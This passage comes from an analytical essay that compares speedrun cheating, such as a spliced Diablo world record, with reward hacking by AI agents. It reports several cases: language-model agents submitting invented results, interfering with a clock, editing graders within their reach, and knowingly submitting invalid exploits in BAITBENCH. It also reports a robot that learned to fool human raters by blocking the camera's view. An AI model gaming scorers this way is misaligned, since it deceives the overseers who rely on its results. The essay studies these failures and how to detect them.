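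Groobo denied breaking Speed Demos Archive's rules. He said he had always presented the run as "segmented/spliced" and had used a character editor only for research. Cecil accepts that Groobo may not have meant to deceive anyone, but a segmented category doesn't explain the altered damage or the impossible level. The site removed his *Diablo* runs in September 2024 and offered to restore them if he could provide evidence in his favour. Guinness World Records had not removed its entries when Cecil's team last updated the analysis.

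The case combines several things that language-model agents do. Joining unrelated games resembles DeepSeek-R1-Zero submitting invented results with an empty model file, because in both cases the scorer works normally but receives false evidence. Removing play from a timed video is closer to o3 interfering with a clock. The reviewers who focused on video quality made much the same mistake as a grader that checks only an answer's format.

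The remedies are also similar. Cecil's team exposed the problem by regenerating the dungeons, and Thaman's grader recalculates answers outside the agent's reach. This kind of check can be automatic for a language model, but it took the *Diablo* team months of expert work.

#### Does the scorer have to be a program?

A trial-and-error learner can also fool a human scorer. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which a robot seemed closer to its goal. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its claw between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

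The result resembles a doctored video, but the robot only had to repeat movements that people preferred, and didn't need to understand that it was misleading anyone. Language models sometimes seem to understand more about what they are doing. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven agents worked on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and often submitted exploits they had recognized as invalid. The researchers judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered that share by only 6.2 percentage points.

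Speedrunners have more than instructions to discourage them from cheating. Moderators can ban cheaters or delete their runs, and other players also have reason to care. Hemmingsen argues that speedrunners value shared knowledge of a game more than individual skill. A fake run damages that knowledge because others may waste years trying to copy it. Cecil reports that *Diablo* attempts declined after Groobo's run, and PC Gamer quotes him arguing that the run ended interest in the category.

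Splicing takes little search to discover, and Cecil writes that speedrunners have considered it cheating since the hobby began. So the human and machine records both show that interference with a scorer can be easy to find. They differ because speedrunners forbid it and have people to enforce the ban, whereas developers often leave a grader where an agent can change it.

### Do the objections defeat the comparison?

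Both records favour striking finds. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 anecdotes, and Forward and colleagues acknowledge that their lists contain only glitches that players considered worth documenting. For language models, Thaman and *BAITBENCH* counted ordinary runs as well as hacks, so their results don't depend on which cases people found worth reporting. There are no such counts for speedrunners and very few for older trial-and-error systems. The bias remains for those two groups, so the table doesn't show how common each kind of loophole is.

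Glitch lists also omit most failed searches. This doesn't affect the long delays in the table, because players did take decades to find code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* But it weakens any claim that a loophole doesn't exist. Only an exhaustive search can settle that, and most games are far too large for one, so most gaps in the record remain inconclusive. The *Diablo* team could search exhaustively because they had a precise question and about 2.2 billion valid starting times to check.

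Language models may simply have learned about glitches and exploits from their training text, and they clearly retain details of some games. Fujinuma and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro, while playing one version of *Pokémon*, looked for tea when it needed a soft drink, apparently because it had mixed up two versions. Such familiarity may partly explain why the models' rankings on *Pokémon* and *Tuxemon* differed.

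Reading can't fully explain hacking, though. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 learned from the same initial text, but R1-Zero hacked far more in Thaman's tests. Still, because a model may have read about a loophole beforehand, "found quickly" means that it used the loophole quickly, not necessarily that it learned it quickly.

Games and coding tasks also have different weaknesses. Forward and colleagues found no glitches involving security features in their four Mario games, because the games had no such features. For a language-model agent, file access is one of the main weaknesses. Most software, in turn, has no equivalent of a badly placed wall. Similar faults can also have different effects. A game that runs out of room for objects may lose a barrier, while other software may just slow down.

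The best reply to this objection is to compare how loopholes work instead of what they look like. That is reasonable for leftover state and faulty number handling, which occur in both games and other software. It is much less convincing for boundaries, where the objection largely stands, because reading a grader's file and walking through a gate have little in common beyond reaching something the designer meant to keep closed.

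Finally, speedrunners look for loopholes on purpose. Hemmingsen ranks the wish to subvert programmers' intentions above both skill and shared knowledge in speedrunning. Thaman's agents, by contrast, were told to complete a task, with no suggestion that they look for weaknesses. This makes it unfair to compare how often the two groups exploit loopholes.

Human glitch hunters search on purpose, but this matters less when comparing which loopholes are hard to find. People who search deliberately should find glitches sooner than people who don't, so a glitch that escaped them for decades was probably well hidden, at least in a popular game. Deliberate search isn't always necessary, since LuigiSidekick found the crash in *The Lost Levels* by accident. The *NetHack* case is a closer match than most because both rez0's model and human glitch hunters were looking for bugs on purpose.
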